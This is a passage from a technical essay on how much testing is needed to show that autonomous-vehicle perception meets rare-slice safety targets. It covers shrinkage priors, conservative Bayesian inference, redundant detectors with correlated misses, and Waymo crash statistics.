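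The other slices also provide little evidence about how common such exceptions are. If none of 19 randomly chosen slices is unusual, the 95% upper bound on the share of unusual slices is 15%. Running more tests within those slices doesn't lower this figure, because the sample size is the number of slices. An engineer might therefore allow a 15% chance that the miss rate for wheelchair users is 1%, and otherwise keep the Beta(1, 999) prior. After 100 tests without a miss, the probability of the 1% rate would still be about 7%, so the 95% upper bound on the miss rate would be 1% instead of 0.27%.

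### Better on average, worse on the exception

Shrinkage can reduce the average error across slices and still increase the error on the slice that matters most. Suppose 19 slices have a true miss rate of 0.1%, one has 3%, and each has 100 tests. The table compares each slice's observed miss rate with an estimate shrunk by the Beta(1, 999) prior:

| | Average error, slice alone | Average error, with shrinkage |
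|---|---|---|
| Each ordinary slice | 0.18 points | 0.016 points |
| The unusual slice | 1.3 points | 2.6 points |
| All 20 slices | 0.24 points | 0.15 points |

In a small sample, most of the variation between observed rates is luck, and shrinkage removes most of it. In the unusual slice, the difference from the average is real, but shrinkage removes most of that too. The general formula for the shrunk estimate is

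group average + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (observed rate − group average)

Here τ² is the variance of the true rates between slices, and σ² is the variance due to chance in this slice's sample. With few tests, σ² is large, so the slice's own result gets little weight (9% in the wheelchair example).

In the early 1970s the statisticians Bradley Efron and Carl Morris proposed a remedy, which is to shrink each estimate as usual but never move it further than a fixed distance, such as one standard error, from the observed value. Suppose the detector misses three of the 100 wheelchair users. The observed rate is 3%, with a standard error of 1.7 points, and the Beta(1, 999) prior shrinks it to 0.36%. With the limit, the estimate cannot fall below 1.3%. The limit reduces the average improvement from shrinkage but protects slices with unusual failure rates.

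The rule does not help when a test finds no misses. Shrinkage then moves the observed rate from zero to 0.09%, which is well within the limit. The danger is in the upper bound, which the rule does not cover. Once misses appear, a team can still check whether the slice's own bounds conflict with the pooled ones. After three misses in 100, the slice's own lower 95% bound is 0.82%, which is above the pooled upper bound of 0.70%. In that case the slice is probably unlike the others, and the team should stop pooling it.

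### What experiments have measured

Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, tested pooling on simulated data, where they knew the true results for each group. They simulated five million people and several programs that predicted their risk of heart disease, then estimated each program's accuracy in small demographic groups from samples of 10,000 people. Their method fits a regression to the programs' scores and calculates error rates from the fitted scores. In all six simulated settings, at least one version of the regression gave more accurate estimates than each group's own data alone, and the estimates improved most for the smallest groups.

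However, when the scores depended on combinations of attributes, such as race together with age, a regression that ignored combinations estimated one accuracy measure much worse than the plain method did. The researchers could detect the poor fit by checking the regression on held-out data, and they advise returning to the plain method when the fit is poor. Even the good versions of the regression gave intervals that were slightly too narrow.

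Using a detector's confidence scores helps when misses are rare, because the scores can reveal near misses even when the detector finds every wheelchair user. But the estimated miss rate then depends on the tail of the curve fitted to those scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the cutoff lies 3.1 standard deviations below the mean, the miss rate is 0.1%. A distribution with heavier tails, such as Student's t with five degrees of freedom, gives about 0.5% for the same mean and standard deviation. A hundred scores are too few to tell these two distributions apart reliably.

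In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) used real hospital records to train a program to predict which diabetes patients would soon return to hospital. They drew test sets of 5,000 patients and divided each by race, age and gender into 32 groups. Eight of the groups had fewer than ten patients, including Hispanic women over 80, with six. Their regression contains a term for each attribute and one for each group, with a penalty that keeps most terms near zero. A weak penalty leaves each group's own result unchanged, and a very strong one gives every group the same estimate. They chose a value in between by testing on held-out data.

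Across 20 test sets, this regression and two classical shrinkage formulas were all much more accurate than the plain method, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. The regression's 95% intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. The method of Miller and colleagues gave even narrower intervals, but they missed the true value too often. The researchers knew of no standard way to calculate intervals for the classical formulas.

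Narrowing an interval by 20% is equivalent to collecting about 56% more data, so a group of 25 patients becomes as informative as one of 39. That is useful for a fairness report, but the gain is far too small to make 100 wheelchair users as informative as 2,995. The experiment also measured rates far from zero, such as the 20% of patients the program selected, which is 200 times the miss rate in a typical safety claim. The results may therefore not carry over to rare failures.

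Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable difference between the groups in the share of returning patients that the program overlooked. They warn against reading this as proof that the groups are alike, because the samples were too small to tell. Similarly, a perception team that finds no difference between wheelchair users and other pedestrians in 100 tests has not shown that pooling them is safe.

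The same study shows that repeated recordings of each speaker can distort a regression. In 4,282 recordings of 105 speakers, the error rates of speech recognisers seemed to depend on the combination of race and gender. When the researchers averaged the results for each speaker, separate effects of race and gender were enough to explain the differences. Shrinkage also moved the estimates for Black men, who had the highest error rates, towards the average.

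*Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024) measured how badly intervals can fail for unusual groups by simulating clinical trials with 25 patient groups in six scenarios. Shrinkage reduced the average error, and for groups that resembled the rest, its 95% intervals tended to contain the true effect more than 95% of the time. For one unusual group, they contained it only 78% of the time, while intervals calculated without shrinkage contained it 94% to 97% of the time for every group. Shrinkage is still useful for predicting many groups at once, but a safety claim about one chosen slice has a different goal. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites evidence from pairs of identical drug trials that shrinkage can predict results across groups better than standard methods.

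### Earlier evidence as a prior

A prior can also come from earlier cases instead of other slices. This is pooling over time, and it similarly assumes that the earlier cases resemble the present ones.

For the screening test that flagged Smith's newborn daughter, Winkler and colleagues used the same Beta(1, 999) prior as in the wheelchair example. They had about 13,000 real screening results, which outweighed the prior by 13 to one. In the wheelchair example, the prior outweighs the tests by ten to one, so nearly all the argument has to be about whether the prior is justified.

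The shape of a prior can affect the bound even when the prior seems weak. For the new contrast agent that 167 patients had received without a serious reaction, Winkler and colleagues suggest a prior with a mean of 0.15%, the known risk of the old agent, and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. The beta distribution that fits these two statistics carries only as much weight as data from 28 patients. Yet it lowers the upper bound from 1.8% to 0.11%, because it implies roughly a two-thirds chance that the reaction affects fewer than one patient in a million. Neither statistic implies that belief, and few doctors would hold it about a new drug.

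In *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) use priors to plan road tests of lidar and radar. They give an example of why priors matter. Suppose a fifth of the sensors that manufacturers test meet the safety target and the rest fall just short of it. If the good sensors pass half the time and the others pass 5% of the time, the usual error rate, almost 30% of the sensors that pass will fall short of the target.

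Their prior is a gamma distribution, the counterpart of the beta for errors per hour. Its parameters act as counts of earlier errors and earlier hours, and the test adds to both. For a target of one dangerous error in ten million hours, they use the Jeffreys prior, which counts as half an error in zero hours, and calculate that the sensor must complete 19.2 million hours without an error. The standard calculation requires 30 million. The Jeffreys formula requires fewer hours because it is wrong more often, not because it uses any knowledge about the sensor. By contrast, ten million error-free hours from earlier testing would reduce the requirement by the same amount, provided that the sensor and the conditions were the same.

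Berk and colleagues divide the driving time by weather, with 5% of it, or 960,000 hours, in snow. This makes the average error rate over all weather correct, but it also merges the slices. Even if the sensor made no errors in snow, the same calculation could bound its error rate there no lower than one per 500,000 hours, which is 20 times the target.

### The worst prior that fits the evidence

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a distribution almost identical to the one in the wheelchair example, Beta(1, 1000), to illustrate a belief that is hard to justify. An assessor can more easily defend a single statement, such as an 80% chance that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Many priors fit such a statement. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion, so the result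 does not depend on details nobody can defend.

Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the miss rate is at most ε and wants to show that it is below a target t. After n tests without a miss, the least favourable prior puts the probability θ exactly at ε, because a good detector at that rate is the least likely to produce a clean test. It puts the remaining probability just above t, because a bad detector there is the most likely to produce one. The confidence that the rate meets the target is then

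θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − t)^n]

For a target of 0.1% and an ε of 0.01%, this formula gives the following test sizes:

| Confidence before the test that the miss rate is at most 0.01% | Clean tests for 95% confidence in 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 830 |
| Standard test, no prior | 2,995 |

The method saves tests only if the assessor is already at least 56% confident that the detector is ten times better than required. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* gives the corresponding figures for showing that a self-driving car kills no more people per mile than human drivers. The standard calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the car is 100 times safer than a human needs 69 million, and one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

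The authors expect such confidence to come mainly from simple backup systems that engineers can check by conventional methods. There is no comparable evidence for a neural network's performance on wheelchair users. If the 90% comes from good results on other slices, the calculation is another form of pooling, and we still need to know whether wheelchair users are different.

A favourable prior can also increase the number of tests needed after a failure. If the detector misses one wheelchair user, the assessor with 90% prior confidence needs about 7,660 tests in total, compared with 4,742 for the standard test. This assumes that the miss rate cannot be below one in a million. The least favourable prior now places the good detectors at that lowest rate, where even one miss would be very unlikely. If the assessor cannot rule out a perfect detector, no number of further tests is enough.

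*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) reports a similar effect for a safety monitor that can fail by overlooking a danger or by intervening needlessly. If the log records only that the monitor failed once, further operation without failures can restore the assessor's confidence. If it records that the failure was an overlooked danger, the worst-case confidence drops to zero and stays there, because the assessor's stated beliefs allow for good monitors whose only failures are false alarms. The assessor can avoid this by stating a lowest plausible rate for each kind of failure. Salako and Muhammad conclude that vague failure records can make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

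### Old results after an update

Developers retrain detectors often and would like to count earlier tests as evidence for the new version. Littlewood and colleagues studied the most favourable case, in which an assessor is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one. They proved that even then, using the distribution of the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new one is too optimistic.

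In one example, the old system's failure rate has a Beta(0.9, 900) distribution, with a mean of about 0.1%. Using this as the prior for the new system gives an expected failure rate of 0.0083% after 10,000 clean tests, while the worst case is 0.0138%. After 100,000 clean tests, the worst case is three times the figure calculated from that prior. The old system may have been very bad, and a replacement that improves on it may still be moderately bad. Tests are less likely to expose a moderately bad system than a very bad one, so clean results are weaker evidence that the new system isn't moderately bad.

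Certainty is also unrealistic. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor has some confidence that the new version is no worse. The table shows how much clean driving the new version needs, with the same formula applied to a detector that has passed 830 stroller tests:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles for the car | Further stroller tests |
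|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million | 240 |
| 80% | 170 million | 2,190 |

If we are only 80% confident that the new version compares well with the old, it needs more testing than the old one did, because the old one started with a 90% prior belief in its design. Testing the old version more eventually increases the number of tests the new one needs. If the old version had passed 10,000 stroller tests instead of 830, the new one would need nearly 3,000. Such a long clean record suggests that the old version was almost perfect, which leaves open the possibility that the update made it worse.

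The same reasoning applies when the detector stays the same but its surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven through the winter and will now drive through the summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that the summer is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. When added to 200 clean summer scenarios, the winter scenarios raise the confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1% from 84% to 90%, and further winter driving adds almost nothing. The comparison also covers driving as a whole, and summer may be easier on average but still bring more strollers or more glare.

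Changes other than updates to the detector's weights also matter. For services built on language models, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists the system prompt, retrieval, filters and routing as parts of the tested configuration, and recommends stating in advance which changes require a new assessment.

A perception team can often do better than reusing old results by running the new version on the old recordings. This takes little effort, and the team doesn't have to assume that the update did no harm. It works only if nobody has trained or tuned the detector on those recordings. A team can't rerun road miles this way, because the car's actions change what happens next.

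### Labels from a machine

Prediction-powered inference combines a small set of human labels with a much larger set of machine labels. Suppose people have checked the detector's results on 300 strollers, and a second program judges whether the detector missed each of 100,000 others. The program makes mistakes, but the 300 checked cases show how often. Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, give the estimate in this form:

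miss rate on human labels + λ × (machine rate on unchecked cases − machine rate on checked cases)

The term in brackets corrects for luck in which 300 strollers were checked. If the program's labels give a higher miss rate for the unchecked strollers than for the checked ones, the checked strollers were probably easier than average, and the correction raises the estimate. The factor λ sets the correction's weight, and setting it to zero ignores the machine labels.

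The gain depends on how closely the program's labels follow the human ones. If ρ is the correlation between them, and the number of machine labels is very large, the best choice of λ makes the 300 human labels worth 300/(1 − ρ²). Rare misses make a high correlation hard to reach, because even a few false reports outnumber the real misses. For a detector that misses 0.1% of strollers, and a program that catches 90% of those misses, the results are:

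| False reports by the program | ρ² | What 300 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 324 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.43 | 522 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.81 | 1,580 |

A program that is right on about 99% of strollers therefore adds almost nothing. Even this small gain disappears if the program misses the same strollers as the detector.

Li and Ignatiadis add a second step, which shrinks the estimates for many tasks towards their common average. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) notes a familiar drawback of this shrinkage, which is that it reduces the total error but can invalidate the conclusion about any single task.

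If the detector misses none of the 300 checked strollers, the human labels are all the same, so their correlation with the machine labels is undefined and the team cannot use the data to choose λ. If the program also reports no misses among the 300, the usual formula treats the program as free of error, although the 300 cases are consistent with it overlooking misses on up to 1% of strollers. The team can find failures with little labelling by having people check every stroller that the program reports as missed. But to show that the detector and the program together overlook fewer than one stroller in 1,000, the team still needs 2,995 strollers that people have labelled independently of both.

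## Splitting the proof between redundant detectors

A car with a camera and lidar can brake for a stroller if either sensor's detector reports one, so the pair fails only when both detectors miss the same stroller. If their misses are independent, each detector's miss rate can be much higher than the target for the pair, and confirming that each meets this looser limit takes far fewer than 2,995 strollers. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), an early argument for this design, pointed out that sensors with overlapping views give a car redundancy but not independence. It proposed separate channels, each able to keep the car driving safely if the other fails.

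### The square-root argument

If two detectors each miss a stroller with probability p, and their misses are independent, both miss it with probability p². For a target joint miss rate of 0.1%, each detector may miss up to √0.001, or about 3.2%, of strollers. With three detectors, each may miss up to 10%.

Gottschalk and colleagues turn this into a test size. For d detectors, a target rate t for the whole system and a permitted error α, each detector needs about

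ln(d/α) / t^(1/d)

tests without a miss. The d in the logarithm divides the permitted error among the detectors, as in a test of several slices. For the 0.1% target at 95% confidence, the exact calculation gives 115 strollers with two detectors and 39 with three.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that makes the test still shorter. The paper uses a product of probabilities to bound the chance that an AI agent passes all the steps needed to complete a dangerous task. For two detectors, the rule requires only 47 strollers, provided that neither detector misses any. Two independent detectors that each miss 3.2% of strollers would both detect all 47 only 4.9% of the time.

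Without the assumption of independence, testing 47 strollers with no misses would bound the pair's miss rate at 6.2%. The assumption lowers that bound to 0.1%, which would otherwise require testing more than 2,900 additional strollers without a miss.

Gottschalk and colleagues applied the argument to their best-case estimate of 1.5 trillion frames for proving that a car's perception is safer than a human driver. Using two independent detectors reduces this to 52 million frames, and using three reduces it to 1.5 million. These figures treat a kilometre of driving as one test, so each of the two detectors has to be tested over about 261,000 km. If one frame were one test, the same formula would give 5.2 million frames for two detectors, a tenth as many, because failures in the same kilometre but different frames would no longer count as joint failures.

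### What a small correlation costs

The correlation ρ between two detectors' misses is 1 if they always miss the same strollers and 0 if their misses are independent. When both have the miss rate p, the chance that both miss is

p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

The correlation ρ between two detectors' misses is the excess of their joint miss rate over p², divided by the variance p(1 − p), where p is the miss rate of each detector. The joint miss rate is therefore p² + ρp(1 − p). For a good detector p is small, so the second term is about ρp, which shrinks much more slowly than p² as p falls.

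With a correlation of only 0.01, the best case of Gottschalk and colleagues rises from 52 million frames to 37 billion. The effect is much milder for a less strict target. This table gives the number of clean tests per detector at 95% confidence, assuming that the team knows the correlation exactly:

| Correlation | Target of 0.1% | Target of one in ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 115 | 11,700 |
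| 0.01 | 135 | 369,000 |
| 0.1 | 398 | 3.7 million |
| 0.4 | 1,480 | 15 million |
| 0.6 | 2,214 | 22 million |
| One detector alone | 2,995 | 30 million |

Correlation starts to matter when it is about the square root of the target, which is 0.03 for a target of 0.1% and 0.0003 for one in ten million. A claim about one slice can therefore tolerate more correlation than a claim about fatal accidents per kilometre. But at a correlation of 0.6, splitting the proof reduces the number of strollers needed for the slice claim by only a quarter.

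### Errors that neural networks share

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between two networks' errors on two standard image collections, one of handwritten letters and one of tiny colour photographs in ten categories. They trained pairs of small networks and varied whether the two shared their training images, their architecture and the method of setting their initial weights. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.74 in all eight combinations.

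Training the networks on separate images reduced the correlation between their errors the most, from 0.71 to about 0.58 for letters and from about 0.74 to 0.66 for photographs. Changing the architecture or the initial weights had almost no effect. In the most different pair for letters, each network misread about 10%. If their errors were independent, both would misread 1.1% of the letters, but a correlation of 0.58 implies that both misread about 6.5%.

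Some images are hard for any network, which could explain part of the overlap. The researchers therefore sorted the images by how uncertain the networks were about them. The correlation fell to about 0.25 for the most uncertain images but was close to 1 for those the networks were most confident about. The networks thus nearly always shared their confident mistakes, although wrong labels in the test set could produce the same pattern.

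They also tried penalizing networks for shared mistakes during training. A strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3 but cut average accuracy from 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty left the correlation at about 0.5 and raised the pair's joint accuracy by almost one percentage point.

Giving each network different input worked better. When five networks each saw three-dimensional digits from a different angle, the average correlation was about 0.25 even without a penalty. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that the lowest correlations they found would reduce the required data by at most a factor of ten. They add that experiments on toy images cannot show how cameras, lidar and radar behave together.

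### Why a low correlation is hard to prove

Suppose each detector misses 3.2% of strollers. For the pair to meet the 0.1% target, the second detector must miss no more than 3.2% of the strollers that the first one misses. To show this, the team needs 94 strollers that the first detector missed, and the second must find all of them. Because the first detector misses only 3.2% of strollers, collecting 94 misses takes about 3,000 strollers, as many as testing the pair directly.

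Better detectors don't reduce the number of strollers needed. If each detector misses 1% of strollers, the second is allowed to miss up to 10% of the ones the first misses. Showing that it stays within this limit takes only 29 of the first detector's misses, but the first detector misses only one stroller in 100, so the team again needs about 2,900 strollers.

Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the sampling error of a correlation, which is about 1/√N after N tests when the true value is zero. The correlation must be at most about √t, so N must be at least about 2.7/t at 95% confidence, compared with 3/t for the direct test. The correlation is undefined if neither detector misses anything, as it is for repeated frames in a clean test.

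A team with that many strollers may as well run both detectors on them and count the joint misses, which requires no assumption about correlation. Multiplying the detectors' separate miss rates saves tests only if other evidence, such as knowledge of how the detectors work, justifies assuming that their misses are independent.

### A driverless freight train with six channels

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) applies the product argument to driverless freight trains that travel at up to 120 km/h. The design has three modules, each with two camera channels, one using a neural network and the other using conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either channel detects one, and the train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track. The system therefore misses an obstacle only if all six channels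 miss it.

They assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles and that the train meets an obstacle, or has degraded camera data, twice a day. If all the channels are independent, the calculation is short:

- one module misses 0.04², or 0.16%, of obstacles
- all three modules miss 0.0016³, or about four in a billion
- at two obstacles a day, that is 3.4 undetected obstacles in ten billion hours

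The paper adopts a limit of one failure in ten million hours, so the design appears to be almost 300 times better than required. The same formula gives one module alone a failure rate more than a thousand times the limit, about twice the rate printed in the paper. The paper concludes that the design can be certified today with cameras alone.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on failures being independent. If the modules' failures have a correlation of 0.01, the weak correlation that Gottschalk and colleagues use as an example, the rate rises to about 1.5 in ten million hours, which is over the limit. The rate also exceeds the limit if one obstacle in 800,000 is of a kind that all six channels overlook. Ruling that out directly would take about 2.5 million obstacles, or more than 3,000 years for one train that meets two a day.

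#### Testing for independence

Gleirscher and colleagues propose testing whether the two channels of a module are independent. Engineers would run both channels on the same images and use a program to mark the pixels each channel relied on for its answer. They would then use a chi-squared test, a standard check for a statistical link between two variables, to look for dependence between the two sets of pixels. If they found any, they would retrain the network on other data or change its structure.

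This test measures which pixels the channels rely on, which doesn't establish whether they fail together. Two channels could rely on different pixels and still both miss a person in white clothing against snow. Two good channels could also rely on the same pixels simply because those pixels show the obstacle. A finding of no dependence may only mean that the test used too few images. For weather that blinds every camera, such as fog or snow, Gleirscher and colleagues rely on at least one channel detecting the fault and stopping the train.

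#### Looking for unseen kinds of obstacle

Their second proposal is to search for kinds of obstacle that the network fails to recognise. The search starts by grouping the images that the network classifies as obstacles. Two images belong to the same group if one can change gradually into the other without altering the network's output along the way. For the conventional channel, a group consists of images that take the same path through the program.

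Testers then draw random obstacle images from a large database until every group has appeared. This is known as the coupon collector's problem, and with ten equally common groups it takes about 29 draws on average. The testers then assume that an undiscovered kind of obstacle has some small probability of appearing in each draw, and calculate how many more draws should reveal it. If it doesn't appear, they conclude with a stated confidence that the known groups are complete.

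The method can organise a search, but the rule of three still applies. If a hidden kind of obstacle makes up 0.1% of the total, it takes 2,995 random draws to have a 95% chance of finding an example, however many groups are known. More draws won't reveal a kind that is missing from the database.

Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) develop this test further in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* and add an upper confidence limit for the network's remaining error rate. They consider driverless high-speed passenger trains infeasible for now because existing obstacle detection is reliable enough only up to 120 km/h.

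#### Where the two studies disagree

Both groups accept the product formula for independent detectors. They differ on whether engineers may assume independence and on what could justify it. Gottschalk and colleagues ran chi-squared tests on the networks' errors and rejected independence for every pair in their first set of experiments. Gleirscher and colleagues report no measured correlation between misses.

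The train design has one advantage that those experiments did not cover. Shared training data raised the correlation most, and a conventional image-processing program has no training data to share with a neural network. This makes the assumption more plausible within a module, though hardly to the precision the calculation needs. It helps less between modules, since the design has three neural networks and three conventional programs, all processing camera images of the same track. Gleirscher and colleagues also acknowledge that the European rail standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, and they turn to a newer American standard, ANSI/UL 4600, to cover machine-learning errors.

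### Camera and lidar on the same objects

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the nuScenes validation split and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. Their counts make it possible to compare the actual joint misses with the product:

| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both, if independent | Both, measured | Correlation |
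|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% | 0.40 |
| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 29.4% | 37.1% | 0.31 |
| Bicycles | 64.5% | 60.2% | 38.8% | 46.0% | 0.31 |
| Within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.16 |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% | 0.29 |
| Beyond 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% | 0.51 |

Distance explains part of the correlation, because distant objects are hard for both sensors to detect. But even within 10 m, the detectors miss the same object almost twice as often as they would if their misses were independent. A correlation of 0.16 would raise the number of strollers needed to test a 0.1% target from 115 to about 610.

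The miss rates are high partly because the study counts each labelled box separately, includes objects far from the car, and treats a badly placed box as a miss. A much better pair of detectors, measured per encounter, could have a higher or lower correlation.

Occlusion is one likely shared cause. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) compared three camera and three lidar detectors on pedestrians and found that occlusion strongly affected all six. Other shared causes arise inside the car. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) considers independence reasonable when sunlight blinds a camera while the radar keeps working, but not when a software fault freezes or delays the sensor data before the car combines it.

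Radar has a different weakness. In *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), the radar had considerable difficulty tracking pedestrians, and the combined system depended on the camera to compensate. If a radar misses half of all strollers, the combined miss rate is at best half the camera's, even if the two sensors' misses are independent.

Werling and colleagues, whose safety concept for BMW relies on three kinds of sensor, likewise warn that using different sensor principles can reduce common causes of failure but not eliminate them. In their review of ways to shorten road tests, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) object that a fully independent second channel for a function as complex as emergency braking is usually neither affordable nor desirable, so the approach mostly suits parts of a system.

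### Different models on the same images

Some manufacturers might prefer to add a second program rather than a second sensor. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested this on 2,000 images from a driving simulator. A single detector was wrong on 19.4% of objects on average, counting both misses and false alarms. Five different detectors were all wrong on 4.4%. If their errors were independent, five detectors with that 19.4% error rate would all be wrong on less than 0.03%.

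They also compared all 21 pairs from a pool of seven detectors. Two models from the same family, YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, were both wrong on 14.5% of objects, about four times the rate expected if their errors were independent. FCOS and SSD, the pair with the fewest shared errors, were both wrong on 7.1%, still nearly twice the rate expected under independence. Running one detector on five cameras helped less than running five detectors on one camera, since the single detector was wrong in all five views on 9.7% of objects. The cameras were at most 1.2 m apart, so they often had the same obstructed view.

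Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) found a similar pattern in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, a study for the insurance industry. On small photographs, the errors of two convolutional networks correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of other kinds of model. This somewhat supports the freight train's mixture of methods, although the researchers did not try to make their models accurate and tested them on only 500 images.

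More accurate models may not make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard and 60% on another, and more accurate models agreed more often. Whether object detectors follow the same trend is an open question, but if they do, it is a serious problem for a safety argument that relies on two very good detectors.

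### Rare objects

None of these measurements covers strollers or wheelchairs separately. Cao and colleagues say that rare categories appear too seldom in their data to support separate conclusions. A team cannot assume that the correlation measured across all pedestrians holds for a rare class, because the causes of shared misses may differ.

There is good reason to expect more shared failures, because driving datasets contain few examples of rare classes, and a camera and a lidar on the same car record the same drives. If a company trains both detectors on nuScenes, both learn from the same 55 strollers, and a stroller design absent from those 55 is new to both.

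Suppose that one stroller in 100 has such a design and that both detectors always miss it but find all the others. Each detector then has a miss rate of 1%, and so does the pair. There is a 31% chance that both detectors find all of the same 115 strollers. If they do, the product argument would put the pair's miss rate below 0.1%, a tenth of its true value. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues similarly warn that if one hidden factor decides whether an AI agent passes each step, the agent is as likely to pass two steps as one.

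A second detector is still worth having, because it can reduce misses even when it doesn't shorten the test. If two detectors each miss 0.5% of strollers, with a correlation of 0.1 between their misses, the pair misses about 0.05%. Either detector alone would almost never detect all 2,995 strollers, but the pair has a 21% chance of doing so.

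## What records of deployed fleets show about rare slices

A car in daily service encounters real strollers in ordinary locations and lighting. A large fleet can encounter thousands in a short time, far more than a test team could stage, but its operator usually publishes only the crashes.

### From 1.3 million miles to 271 million

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet has to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that its rate is lower. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Paddock said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles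 at the time.

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to its safety page. It drove 50.7 million of those miles from April through June, and at that pace it would have passed 275 million in early July.

The distance alone doesn't complete the proof, because the calculation also assumes that nobody has died. Waymo publishes no separate count of fatal crashes and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, up to the end of 2024. Human drivers in the same urban areas would be expected to have about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance. A fleet with the same fatal-crash rate would have a one-in-three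 chance of having none.

### Injury crashes by type

Injury crashes are common enough to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. To estimate how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance, Waymo starts with police records of human drivers' crashes in the areas where it operates, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most and adjusts for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that drivers don't report.

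The table covers crashes up to June 2026 in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault. The two-sided 95% intervals come from the exact Poisson formula, the counterpart of the exact binomial bound for events per mile, and treat the human figure as known:

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
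| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63% to 92% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69% to 91% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90% to over 99% |
| Secondary (after an earlier collision) | 55 | 23 | 59% | 37% to 73% |

If the human figures are right, luck cannot plausibly explain any of these differences. Crashes that set off an airbag are rarer, and for two types there are too few to show clearly whether Waymo's rate differs from that of human drivers. Waymo had nine head-on crashes of this kind where human drivers would have had 13, which is consistent with anything from 68% fewer to 31% more. It had 19 secondary crashes where 30 were expected, a borderline difference that Waymo does not mark as significant.

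The latest peer-reviewed analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. Waymo's researchers reported 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark, with an interval of 87% to 99%. Crashes that injured pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists were also significantly rarer.

The counts grow slowly. Waymo's figures for March 2026 show six injury crashes with pedestrians, nine with cyclists and six with motorcyclists. Another 50.7 million miles added one pedestrian crash, no cyclist crashes and two motorcyclist crashes. This leaves very little data to divide into slices. Suppose one in 100 pedestrian injury crashes involves a stroller. Human drivers would then be expected to have about 0.9 such crashes over the mileage in Waymo's whole record, and a fleet with the same crash rate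 would have a 39% chance of having none. Showing that Waymo has a lower rate of stroller crashes than human drivers would take about 875 million miles without one.

### How much depends on the human benchmark

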